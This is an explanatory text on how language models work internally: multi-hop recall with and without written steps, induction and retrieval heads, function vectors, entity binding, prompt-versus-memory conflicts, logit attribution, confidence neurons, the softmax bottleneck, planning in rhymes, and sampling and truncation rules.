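Writing out the steps makes chaining facts so much easier because each written name gives the model access to another row of the embedding table. If the model writes "Texas", the program fetches the embedding for "Texas" and runs every layer again at the new position. In a real model, the early layers could then add the capital as they would if the prompt had named Texas. In earlier experiments, a chain of thought helped even with single facts, so this can't be its only benefit.

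Ravfogel and colleagues used a counting argument to show that a model that doesn't write out its steps can't avoid these requirements. A model with a fixed number of bits can produce only a limited number of different answer tables, so if more tables are possible, it must get some of them wrong. With $N$ people and $R$ relations, there are $(N!)^R$ possible lists of facts. Two lists give the same answers to every chained question only if reshuffling the people in the same way before every relation turns one list into the other. At most $N!$ lists can therefore share a table, which leaves at least $(N!)^{R-1}$ different tables. For example, three people and two relations give 36 lists and at least six tables.

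This first count shows only that the facts must be somewhere in the weights or embeddings, and it doesn't grow with the number of steps. To account for the steps, a second count uses a group of people whose chains of connections never meet, so the end points can vary independently. A question about Anna contains only her embedding and those of the relations, so the model can't look up her dentist's embedding on the way. If Anna's embedding is too small to hold all $R^k$ answers, the other weights must hold the rest. This argument doesn't apply when the model writes out the steps, because it then reads the dentist's embedding too.

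Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is probably too weak for embeddings of intermediate size. The bound also implies nothing about steps unless there are at least $2R^{2k}$ people, which is 200 million for ten relations and four steps. The second count seems to leave out the unembedding vectors of the possible answers, which the model compares with its final vector and which could also hold information about the facts. The claim that nothing more efficient is possible depends on this count, though the three constructions don't.

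The researchers then trained one-layer transformers on data about 2,048 people, with up to 16 relations and chains of one, two or four steps. Models that wrote out the steps and could learn their embeddings answered almost perfectly, even with four steps and 16 relations. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew. Models with frozen random embeddings failed in nearly all settings, with or without written steps. In most of these tests, the researchers supplied the correct intermediate answers, but models with learned embeddings did about as well when they had to generate their own.

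Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the models' failures without written steps to their embeddings being too small for the growing number of answers. But both of their constructions for this case need a layer for each step, and the trained models had only one layer. The models may therefore have failed because they had too few layers. Training models with two and four layers on the same questions would help to tell these explanations apart.

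## How information given in the prompt is found and when it overrides memory

A user can tell a model that the spare key is under the blue pot and ask about it ten pages later. The key's location exists only in activations that the model computed from the prompt, not in its weights, so attention has to find the right earlier position and copy the information to the last position. Attention heads also extract an attribute from an earlier position when a model recalls the capital of France, but in that case the attribute came from the weights.

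The prompt can contradict what the model learned in training. If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, the model can copy "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from its weights.

### Continuing a repeated sequence

The simplest way for a model to use a prompt is to continue a pattern that has already occurred in it. Suppose a text mentions an invented person, Velm Orkas, and later contains "Velm" again. If each name is one token, the text has the form A B ... A, and the model should continue with B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads in different layers that do this together.

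The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies information about that token. The vector at "Orkas" then represents both "Orkas" and the fact that "Velm" came before it.

The second is the induction head, in a later layer. At the second "Velm", it computes its query from the current token, while its keys come from what the first head copied. The query matches the key at "Orkas" because the token before "Orkas" was "Velm". The induction head therefore attends to "Orkas" and copies that token's identity, which raises the logit of "Orkas". In the four-token text "Velm Orkas left Velm", if the matching key scores 5 and the other three score 0, the head places $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 98 per cent, of its attention on "Orkas".

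Induction heads work for any pair of tokens, so researchers look for them by giving a model a prompt in which a random sequence of tokens appears twice. A head qualifies if, during the second appearance, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and raises that token's logit.

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. In the models they tracked during training, this ability improved sharply when induction heads formed. When they changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads greatly reduced the ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

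*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but still beat chance, so something else in it must also have helped. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

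Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the training time a simplified transformer needs to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length therefore roughly quadruples the training time.

### Finding one sentence in a long document

A question about the spare key doesn't have to repeat the words that come just before the answer, so matching the previous token isn't enough. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for attention heads that copy an answer from a long text. They hid a sentence, called the needle, in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question about it. In one needle, the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

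A head counted as copying a token if the model was writing that token and the head's strongest attention was on the same token in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied, its retrieval score is

$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Copying nine of ten tokens gives a score of 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads met this threshold. Chat models and versions trained further on long texts had largely the same retrieval heads as the models they came from.

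Removing the 50 highest-scoring retrieval heads, about 5 per cent of all heads, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 per cent. Removing other heads at random lowered the scores much less. With only some of the retrieval heads removed, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them removed, it wrote a fluent but wrong answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

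In Mistral 7B, removing retrieval heads also harmed answers to questions about recent news articles in the prompt. It hardly changed accuracy on exam questions and mathematics problems when the model answered directly, but reduced it considerably when the model wrote a chain of thought, which it has to keep reading back. The small effect on direct answers suggests that recalling facts from the weights relies much less on these heads. The mathematics problems are weak evidence for this, because a model of that size probably gets few of them right without written steps, so its accuracy could not fall much.

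### Inferring the task from examples

A prompt can also supply a task without naming it. After "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", a model should write "short", which appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few attention heads carry a representation of the task to the last position.

They first averaged each head's output at the end of many prompts for the same task. They then ran the model on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, so that no task could be inferred, and replaced one head's output with its average. If the right answer became more probable, that head carried information about the task. For GPT-J, they kept the ten heads with the largest effects across all tasks, out of 448. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

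$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \text{selected heads}} \bar a_j^{\,t} .$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network made the model perform the task on a single word without examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in Llama 2 70B, counting only words that the model handled correctly when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 1.5 per cent of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2 per cent of the time with it.

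Adding the function vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow. In one of the six tasks, naming a country's capital, the prompt supplies the relation through the function vector, but the capital itself still has to come from the weights.

The same combination occurs in the artificial task that Huang and colleagues used to test their constructed fact-storing layer. Suppose the prompt is "Jack → Boston, Alice → New York, Bob →". Jack was born in Boston and works in New York, and Alice was born in New York and works in Boston. If attention weights the tokens for Jack, Boston, Alice and New York equally, the feed-forward layer receives only their sum, which fits "was born in" and "works in" equally well.

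The trained model solved this by giving both tokens of one example more weight than both tokens of the other. Suppose the weights are 2 for Jack and Boston and 1 for Alice and New York. Each neuron in this layer squares the sum of the weights of the two tokens it matches. "Was born in" then scores $(2+2)^2 + (1+1)^2 = 20$ and "works in" scores $(2+1)^2 + (1+2)^2 = 18$. An induction head, which copies a token that followed an earlier match, would not distinguish the relations in this way. But the result depends on training the model to write the relation before the answer, and it covers only a one-layer transformer.

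### Keeping track of which attribute belongs to whom

A model also has to match people with places when the prompt states the pairs. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not France, which researchers call binding.

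Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model marks both members of a pair with matching tags, or binding IDs. In pair $k$, the activations at the name and the country are

$$h_{\text{name}} = f(\text{name}) + b_k, \qquad h_{\text{country}} = g(\text{country}) + c_k .$$

To find Bob's country, the model would take the tag at "Bob" and retrieve the country with the matching tag. The two tag vectors can differ, as long as later layers match them.

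They tested this by exchanging the tags in Meta's LLaMA 30B. They estimated the difference between the tag vectors of the second and first countries by averaging over many prompts, then added it at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", which should exchange the tags but leave the countries in place. Accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 99 per cent to zero, because the model now connected her with the wrong country. Exchanging the names' tags as well restored accuracy to 97 per cent, and random vectors of the same length had no effect. Altering the position information so that the countries appeared to swap places hardly changed the answers, so the model wasn't simply pairing each name with the nearest country.

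Tags taken from prompts about coloured shapes or fruit also worked reasonably well for people and countries, which suggests that the model reuses them. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model bound pairs differently.

These experiments used only two or three pairs, so at most one pair was in the middle of the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by a pair's place in the order worked well near the beginning and end of the context but was unreliable in between. The models also used a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word it is paired with, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. Binding therefore seems to combine several methods, with each one's contribution depending on where the information is.

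### Two answers at once

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested what models do when the prompt contradicts their memory. They told models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for Poland's capital, and did the same for every pairing of 248 countries with other countries' capitals. Pythia 1.4B answered with the city in the prompt 26 per cent of the time and the one it remembered 43 per cent of the time.

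The model gave the remembered answer more often for countries that appeared frequently in its training text, which is public, and when the city stated in the prompt was famous, such as Beijing. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied more on memory, first for frequently mentioned countries and then for rarer ones.

The researchers looked for heads that favoured one answer by comparing how much each head added to the logits of "Warsaw" and "London". One of the model's 384 heads consistently favoured the remembered capital. Multiplying its value vector by $-0.7$ raised the share of stated answers to 86.2 per cent and reduced remembered ones to 4 per cent. A negative factor makes the head subtract what it would otherwise add, so this result doesn't show that the head normally decides the outcome. Strengthening the head raised remembered answers only from 43 to 50 per cent.

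The head mostly promoted geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to facts from other fields, both the stated and the remembered answers became less common. The head therefore seems to extract geographical attributes rather than act as a general switch between prompt and memory.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 Small on prompts that make a false statement and then repeat it without the last word, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favoured the stated answer over the true one in 96 per cent of these prompts. Several attention heads in its later layers attended to "Google" and raised its logit. Two other heads also attended mainly to "Google" but favoured the true answer, "Apple", by lowering the logit of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple".

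Suppose copying adds 6 to the logit of "Google", recall adds 4 to that of "Apple", and the two suppressing heads together subtract 1 from "Google". "Google" wins by 5 to 4. If the suppression were five times as strong, "Google" would be left with 1 and "Apple" would win, even though recall still adds only 4. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the stated answer by five in the real model, the share of remembered answers rose from 4 to about 50 per cent.

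### What shifts the balance

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found the same specialised heads in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B. They then changed the prompts. The table shows how often GPT-2 Small gave the remembered answer before and after they strengthened the two suppressing heads. Each figure is a share of the answers that named either candidate answer.

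| Prompt | Remembered, before (%) | Remembered, after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Review:" and a repeated sentence | 1.9 | 30.8 |
| "Redefine:" and a repeated sentence | 5.0 | 46.1 |
| "Assess:" and a repeated sentence | 6.4 | 49.1 |
| "Redefine:" and a question | 49.8 | 94.0 |

Asking "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence thus had about as large an effect as changing the heads. A question gives induction heads no exact repetition to continue, which probably explains much of the difference. The 94 per cent excludes the prompts, about a third of the total, that produced neither candidate after the change. Over all prompts, the share is 64 per cent.

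The results also depended on the subject of the facts. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of the product names, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", contained the true answer. With the two heads strengthened, the model usually answered from memory on vehicles, computers, and the internet and telecoms, but on every other subject it still usually gave the answer stated in the prompt.

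The attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, were much less specialised. Switching off the head that most favoured the answer stated in the prompt, or strengthening two that favoured the remembered one, raised the share of remembered answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Either the choice depends on more heads in this model, or the logit lens fails to detect the ones that matter.

Model size also doesn't reliably predict whether a model will answer from the prompt or from memory. Ortu and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B gave the remembered answer in 30 per cent of prompts, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-2 Small, and Yu and colleagues also found that larger models gave it more often. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger than either Pythia or GPT-2 Small, gave the remembered answer half as often as Pythia, though on a different selection of prompts. All of these are base models,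 without the chat training that might teach a model when to trust a user's claim.

A head can also have more functions than a label such as "memory head" suggests. Ortu and colleagues list head 0 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small among those that promote the answer stated in the prompt. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) finds that the same head carries a country's name to the last position when the model recalls that country's capital. The head seems to move whatever it attends to, so its effect depends on the prompt.

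Researchers found induction heads, retrieval heads, function vectors and binding IDs by studying one behaviour at a time, and no account yet predicts which will dominate on a new prompt. After a run, researchers can add up each head's contribution to the logits for "London" and "Warsaw", but the totals match the model's output by construction because logits are sums of such contributions. To test an account, researchers would need to fix the heads and their roles using one set of prompts, then predict which answer the model will choose for new wordings and subjects before running it on them.

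## How the model sets the probabilities of the next token

The attention heads and feed-forward layers retrieve information from the weights or copy it from the prompt, and add it to the vector at the final position. After the last layer, the unembedding and the softmax turn that vector into probabilities for the next token.

### Dividing a logit among the components

The final vector $h$ is the sum of the embedding and every later addition, $h = \sum_i c_i$, so one can calculate how much each component contributed to a logit. The normalisation step before the unembedding complicates this. In Llama models it divides $h$ by $s$, the root mean square of its entries. If one holds $s$ at its value from the actual run, the logit of token $v$ splits exactly:

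$$z_v = \frac{u_v \cdot h}{s} = \sum_i \frac{u_v \cdot c_i}{s} .$$

Researchers call this direct logit attribution. GPT-2 normalizes with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries, and this subtraction can be split in the same way.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", the vectors have only two entries, and the unembedding vectors are $(5, 0)$ for "Paris" and $(0, 5)$ for "a". The components add up to $(7, 1)$, so $s = \sqrt{(49 + 1)/2} = 5$.

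| Component | Vector | Share of the logit for "Paris" | Share of the logit for "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | $(0, 2)$ | 0 | 2 |
| Attention head | $(4, -1)$ | 4 | $-1$ |
| Feed-forward layer | $(3, 0)$ | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | $(7, 1)$ | 7 | 1 |

The head accounts for 5 of the 6 points by which "Paris" leads, but removing it would leave a lead of about 2, not 1. This is because the remaining vector, $(3, 2)$, is shorter, so $s$ falls to about 2.5. In a real model, removing the head would also change the outputs of later components. The attribution shows how the logit is made up in one run, so it can't replace an ablation.

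### The leading candidate at each layer

The logit lens applies the same calculation to the sum so far, recomputing the scale at each layer. In the example, the embedding alone gives "Paris" a logit of 0 and "a" a logit of 7.1. After the head adds its output, they are 6.9 and 1.7, so "Paris" now has the higher logit. In real models this change can come late, as it did in GPT-2 XL at layer 42 of 48 for Elon Musk's birthplace.

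The lens's readings from early layers can be misleading. The embedding at the last position represents only the word "is", so the lens can at most show which tokens tend to follow "is" in general. Yet in the two-token example it gives "a" more than 99.9 per cent of the probability, because the normalisation step stretches even a short vector to the standard length. Early layers may also use different coordinates from the last one, so a strange list of tokens from an early layer is poor evidence about what that layer represents.

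Trained lenses, such as the tuned lens, can correct for differences in coordinates between layers. Training them takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large, so *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) tests training them on only the model's most probable tokens. For GPT-2 Small, using the top 256 reduced peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes and made the lens only slightly less accurate at the final layer. But this training ignores the total probability the model gives to all other tokens, so the lens can't be used to estimate how likely those tokens are.

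### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons change how concentrated the probabilities are without favouring any particular token. Researchers measure this with the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v ,$$

which is zero if one token has all the probability and $\log n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that write large vectors to the residual stream but hardly change the logits directly. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons probably have some use. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons, and the paper showed that they act through the normalisation step.

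In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output lengthens the final vector, which increases $s$ and shrinks all the logits together. If an entropy neuron doubled $s$ in the Paris example, the logits would fall from 7 and 1 to 3.5 and 0.5. "Paris" would still come first, but its probability would drop from 99.8 to 95.3 per cent.

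To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's prediction error changed over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the scale recomputed and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, freezing the scale removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Direct logit attribution would miss these neurons because it holds the scale fixed. The researchers found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B.

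One of GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons slightly increases the error when the model is right, but prevents very large errors when it is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active in repeated text, where induction heads make the model very confident. When researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens and limited the neuron during the repetition to its average activation from the first appearance, the entropy fell by up to 70 per cent. Switching off three induction heads returned the neuron's activity almost to its earlier level, so these heads seem to activate the neuron, which then limits the confidence they create.

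Token-frequency neurons change the logits directly. They add or subtract a multiple of

$$v_{\text{freq}} = \log p_{\text{freq}} - \text{mean}(\log p_{\text{freq}}),$$

where $p_{\text{freq}}$ contains each token's share of the training text. Suppose one token is 100 times as common as another. Adding half of this vector makes the common token ten times as probable, relative to the rare one, as it was before.

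Pythia 410M's probabilities tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies in its public training text when the model was less certain. To find the neurons involved, Stolfo and colleagues compared ordinary ablation with ablation that kept the logits' component along $v_{\text{freq}}$ unchanged. For five selected neurons, keeping this component unchanged removed a substantial part of the ablation's effect.

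One token-frequency neuron brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. The researchers infer that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, and that the neuron corrects for this. They also found token-frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, but the size of the effects varied between models. They studied only models with at most 7 billion parameters and didn't show how much of a current model's confidence depends on such neurons.

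### The softmax bottleneck

The unembedding also limits which probabilities a model can produce. A model of width 4,096 with a vocabulary of 100,000 has to compute 100,000 logits from 4,096 numbers. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) introduced the argument that this is too few.

Take $n$ prompts, put their final vectors in the rows of a matrix $H$, and put the unembedding vectors in the rows of $U$. The table of the model's log-probabilities, with one row per prompt and one column per token, is

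$$\log P = H U^\top - (\log Z)\,\mathbf{1}^\top ,$$

where $Z$ contains each row's softmax denominator and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The first term has rank at most $d$, the width, and the second has rank at most 1, so the whole table has rank at most $d + 1$. If the true log-probabilities have a higher rank, no choice of weights can make every row correct.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, illustrate the restriction with a model of width 1 and three tokens. Suppose the unembedding numbers are 1, 0 and $-1$. A final vector $h$ then gives logits of $h$, 0 and $-h$, so the middle token can never be the single most probable one. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) reports that such tokens are also possible in real models, but rare.

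Suppose that in the same toy model the first token follows 90 per cent of the time, the third 10 per cent, and the middle one never. Training minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually follows. This average is lowest at $h \approx 1.72$, which gives the first token about 83 per cent, the middle one 15 per cent and the third 3 per cent. The middle token gets 15 per cent even though it never occurs, because the model can lower that share only by making the probability of one of the other two less accurate.

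The training objective also penalises small errors of this kind only slightly. Giving a total of 1 per cent to impossible tokens adds only about 0.01 to the average loss, while giving zero probability to a token that occurs makes the loss infinite. Aboulalaâ likewise argues that the choice of objective affects how models treat very unlikely continuations. These errors can add up. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens each had a probability of one in a million, the model would have a 5 per cent chance of drawing one of them, which is why decoding rules often remove unlikely tokens.

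Finlayson and colleagues also proved a limit on these errors. Suppose the model never gives a token less than $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability $p^*$. For any token $i$, the other tokens together then have a probability of at least $e^{-\delta}(1 - p_i^*)$, so

$$p_i \le 1 - e^{-\delta}(1 - p_i^*) \le p_i^* + (1 - e^{-\delta}) .$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the model can overestimate a token's probability by at most about one percentage point. Any token the model gives a probability above about 1% must therefore be a possible continuation, but discarding every token below that threshold will also remove some good ones.

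### How much the bottleneck matters

The limit restricts models less than the difference between 4,096 and 100,000 suggests. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, proved that a width of 2 is enough to put the right token first with very nearly the right probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that $2k$ is the smallest width that can represent an equal choice among any $k$ tokens. A width of 4,096 can therefore represent an equal choice among any set of up to 2,048 tokens, although training may not find the weights for it.

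*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tests whether the limit explains the errors of real models. Izzo counted which tokens followed about 84,000 contexts in Pythia's training text. He then fitted a table of logits to these counts without requiring a transformer to compute it. The table had rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. It matched the counts far better than the largest Pythia model did, so on these contexts the output layer would have allowed much better predictions than the models made. However, the models made about 300 billion predictions during training, and fitting a much larger sample of them might require a higher rank.

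Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer also slows learning. During training, the error signal for all the logits passes back through the unembedding to reach the earlier layers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models, the unembedding removed 95 to 99 per cent of the signal, measured by its length. That loss alone doesn't prove harm, because the removed part might not have helped the earlier layers.

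Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained eight models with the same transformer layers on about 11 billion tokens, with output layers of rank 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model matched the rank-32 model's final loss after only 700 million tokens. However, a low rank also restricts which probabilities the model can express, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect on learning.

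To separate the two, they invented a language in which every text repeats a single token. A transformer can represent this rule for any vocabulary. But a model of width 576 learned it less well as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 tokens it failed at every learning rate they tried. Part of that failure may be because each token appeared only about 300 times, compared with about 40,000 in the smallest vocabulary.

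### Planning beyond the next token

The model outputs probabilities for one token at a time, but the computation behind them can involve words it has not yet produced. Attention lets later positions use results computed at earlier ones, so training can strengthen computations that only become useful several tokens later.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the model's prediction for the last word changed only if they did so at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the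 line with that word in 70 per cent of cases, often with a new sentence leading up to it.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their feature set may not have covered some of the planned words.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans. An internal representation must cause the model to output a particular word or concept later (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for that word or concept (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" that forms at the token "Texas" might meet the first condition but probably doesn't meet the second, since the model would write "is" before any capital.

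Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, released in 2025, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely in cases that models had got wrong, while multiplying random features didn't help.

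When Hanna and Ameisen froze all features except the noun's, the noun's features had a much weaker effect on the logit of "an", so part of the effect must pass through features that choose the article. In another test, adding the noun's features to a prompt often made models write the noun but rarely the article, so the link between noun and article depends on the context.

Qwen-3 models showed less planning in couplets. They stored the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and retrieved it near the end of the second. Changing that sound made larger models produce the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with their normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. Larger models sometimes planned a short phrase, such as "in the night", but rarely a whole line.

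Other open models also differ from Haiku. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break, and strengthening it there changes the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break, and strengthening it there does not change the rhyme, according to *What's the plan?* (2026). Even an active feature might have no effect, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as a planning site only if the output changes when the activation there is replaced with one from a run with a different rhyme.

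In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) applied a similar test to models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. When he replaced the whole residual stream at the line break, at every layer, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. When he instead added a feature for a rhyme word there, the models usually wrote that word at the start of the new line and kept the original rhyme. The replacement test didn't depend on finding the right features, so it is good evidence that these small models don't keep a plan for the rhyme at the line break.

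### What a token's probability means

If the model could represent any distribution, its training loss would be lowest when each probability equalled a frequency in the training text:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of times } v \text{ follows } x}{\text{number of times } x \text{ occurs}} .$$

Real models come close to these frequencies in some contexts. Izzo measured the mismatch as the amount of probability that would have to move to make the model's distribution match the recorded frequencies. The mismatch was at most 0.56 per cent for 20 per cent of the contexts in a sample chosen to include different lengths and frequencies. The best matches were mostly templates and code with only one likely continuation. The worst were often contexts that occurred once or twice, where the model reasonably gave some probability to continuations other than the one recorded.

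The largest model's probabilities also matched the true continuations poorly after frequent contexts that many different tokens could follow. One such context was a line of code that occurred 14,151 times before various variable names. Matching the true distribution would have required moving 79 per cent of the model's probability to other tokens. The true distribution had the entropy of an equal choice among about 310 tokens, while the model's had that of an equal choice among about 1,000.

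Even a model that predicted its training text perfectly could produce false claims. Aboulalaâ points out that a high probability means a continuation is typical, and that nothing in the training objective refers to the world. If 30 per cent of texts completed a sentence with a popular myth, a perfect predictor would give the myth a probability of 30 per cent.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the predictions it gives a probability of 70 per cent are correct, for instance. Stolfo and colleagues cite evidence that language models are fairly well calibrated when they answer questions. Calibration is an average over many predictions, though, so a calibrated model can still give a high probability to a false claim. Gemma 2 9B, for example, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus.

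After a model has learned to predict ordinary text, chat training adjusts its weights to make useful or preferred answers more likely, so its probabilities no longer estimate how often a token follows in ordinary text. Izzo cites evidence that this training mainly makes a model more likely to give a useful answer on the first attempt and doesn't greatly extend what it can do. A chat model's higher probability for an answer may therefore reflect this training rather than better evidence that the answer is true.

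A token's probability also depends on wording. If a model gives "Paris" 84 per cent after "The capital of France is", the other 16 per cent may belong to "a" and "the", which could begin equally correct sentences. In that case, the 16 per cent doesn't measure doubt about the capital. Conversely, "Bridge" may have a probability close to 100 per cent after "Golden Gate", even if the answer is wrong. To estimate a model's confidence in a claim, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways to state it, or use a true-or-false prompt.

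## How one token is chosen from the probabilities

The decoding rule that picks a token from the network's probabilities is ordinary program code outside the network. It has no trained weights, so a user can change the rule without changing the model.

Suppose only four tokens could follow "She moved to", with logits of 4 for "the", 3 for "New", 2 for "London" and 0 for "Bath". The softmax gives them probabilities of about 66, 24, 9 and 1 per cent. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, "the". Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it picks "the" about two times in three and "Bath" about once in 80.

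Most programs let the user set a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_v^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} .$$

At temperature 2 the logits become 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are about 47, 29, 17 and 6 per cent. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are 87, 12, 1.6 and 0.03 per cent. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 per cent, so programs treat a temperature of zero as greedy choice.

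To make the draw, a program can lay the probabilities end to end on a line of length 1 and generate a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, "the" covers the line up to 0.66 and "New" the stretch from there to 0.90, so the number 0.8 picks "New". At temperature 2 the same number picks "London". Aboulalaâ describes an equivalent method that suits graphics processors better, because it needs no sorting or running totals. The program adds separate random noise to each scaled logit and takes the largest result:

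$$\arg\max_v \left(\frac{z_v}{T} + G_v\right), \qquad G_v = -\log(-\log U_v),$$

where each $U_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $s_v = z_v/T$, token $v$ wins with probability

$$\int_0^\infty e^{s_v}\, e^{-y \sum_u e^{s_u}}\, dy = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}},$$

which is the softmax at temperature $T$.

Whether greedy choice or sampling is better depends on the purpose. Suppose the four tokens were rival answers to a factual question and the model's probabilities were calibrated. Greedy choice would be right 66 per cent of the time. Sampling would be right only when the sampled token matched the correct answer, with probability $0.66^2 + 0.24^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.01^2$, or about 50 per cent. But if all four tokens begin acceptable sentences, greedy choice still always writes "the", which makes its output more uniform than the text the model learned from.

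### Removing unlikely tokens

Temperature never reduces a token's probability to zero, so many programs also remove the least probable tokens before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This is called truncation, and the main methods differ in how they set the cutoff.

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the total reaches $p$.
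- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction $m$ of the top token's.

The table applies them to the example.

| Rule | "the" (%) | "New" (%) | "London" (%) | "Bath" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 65.7 | 24.2 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Temperature 2, no truncation | 47.4 | 28.7 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with $k = 2$ | 73.1 | 26.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, min-p with $m = 0.1$ | 66.5 | 24.5 | 9.0 | 0 |
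| Top-p with $p = 0.85$, then temperature 2 | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0 | 0 |
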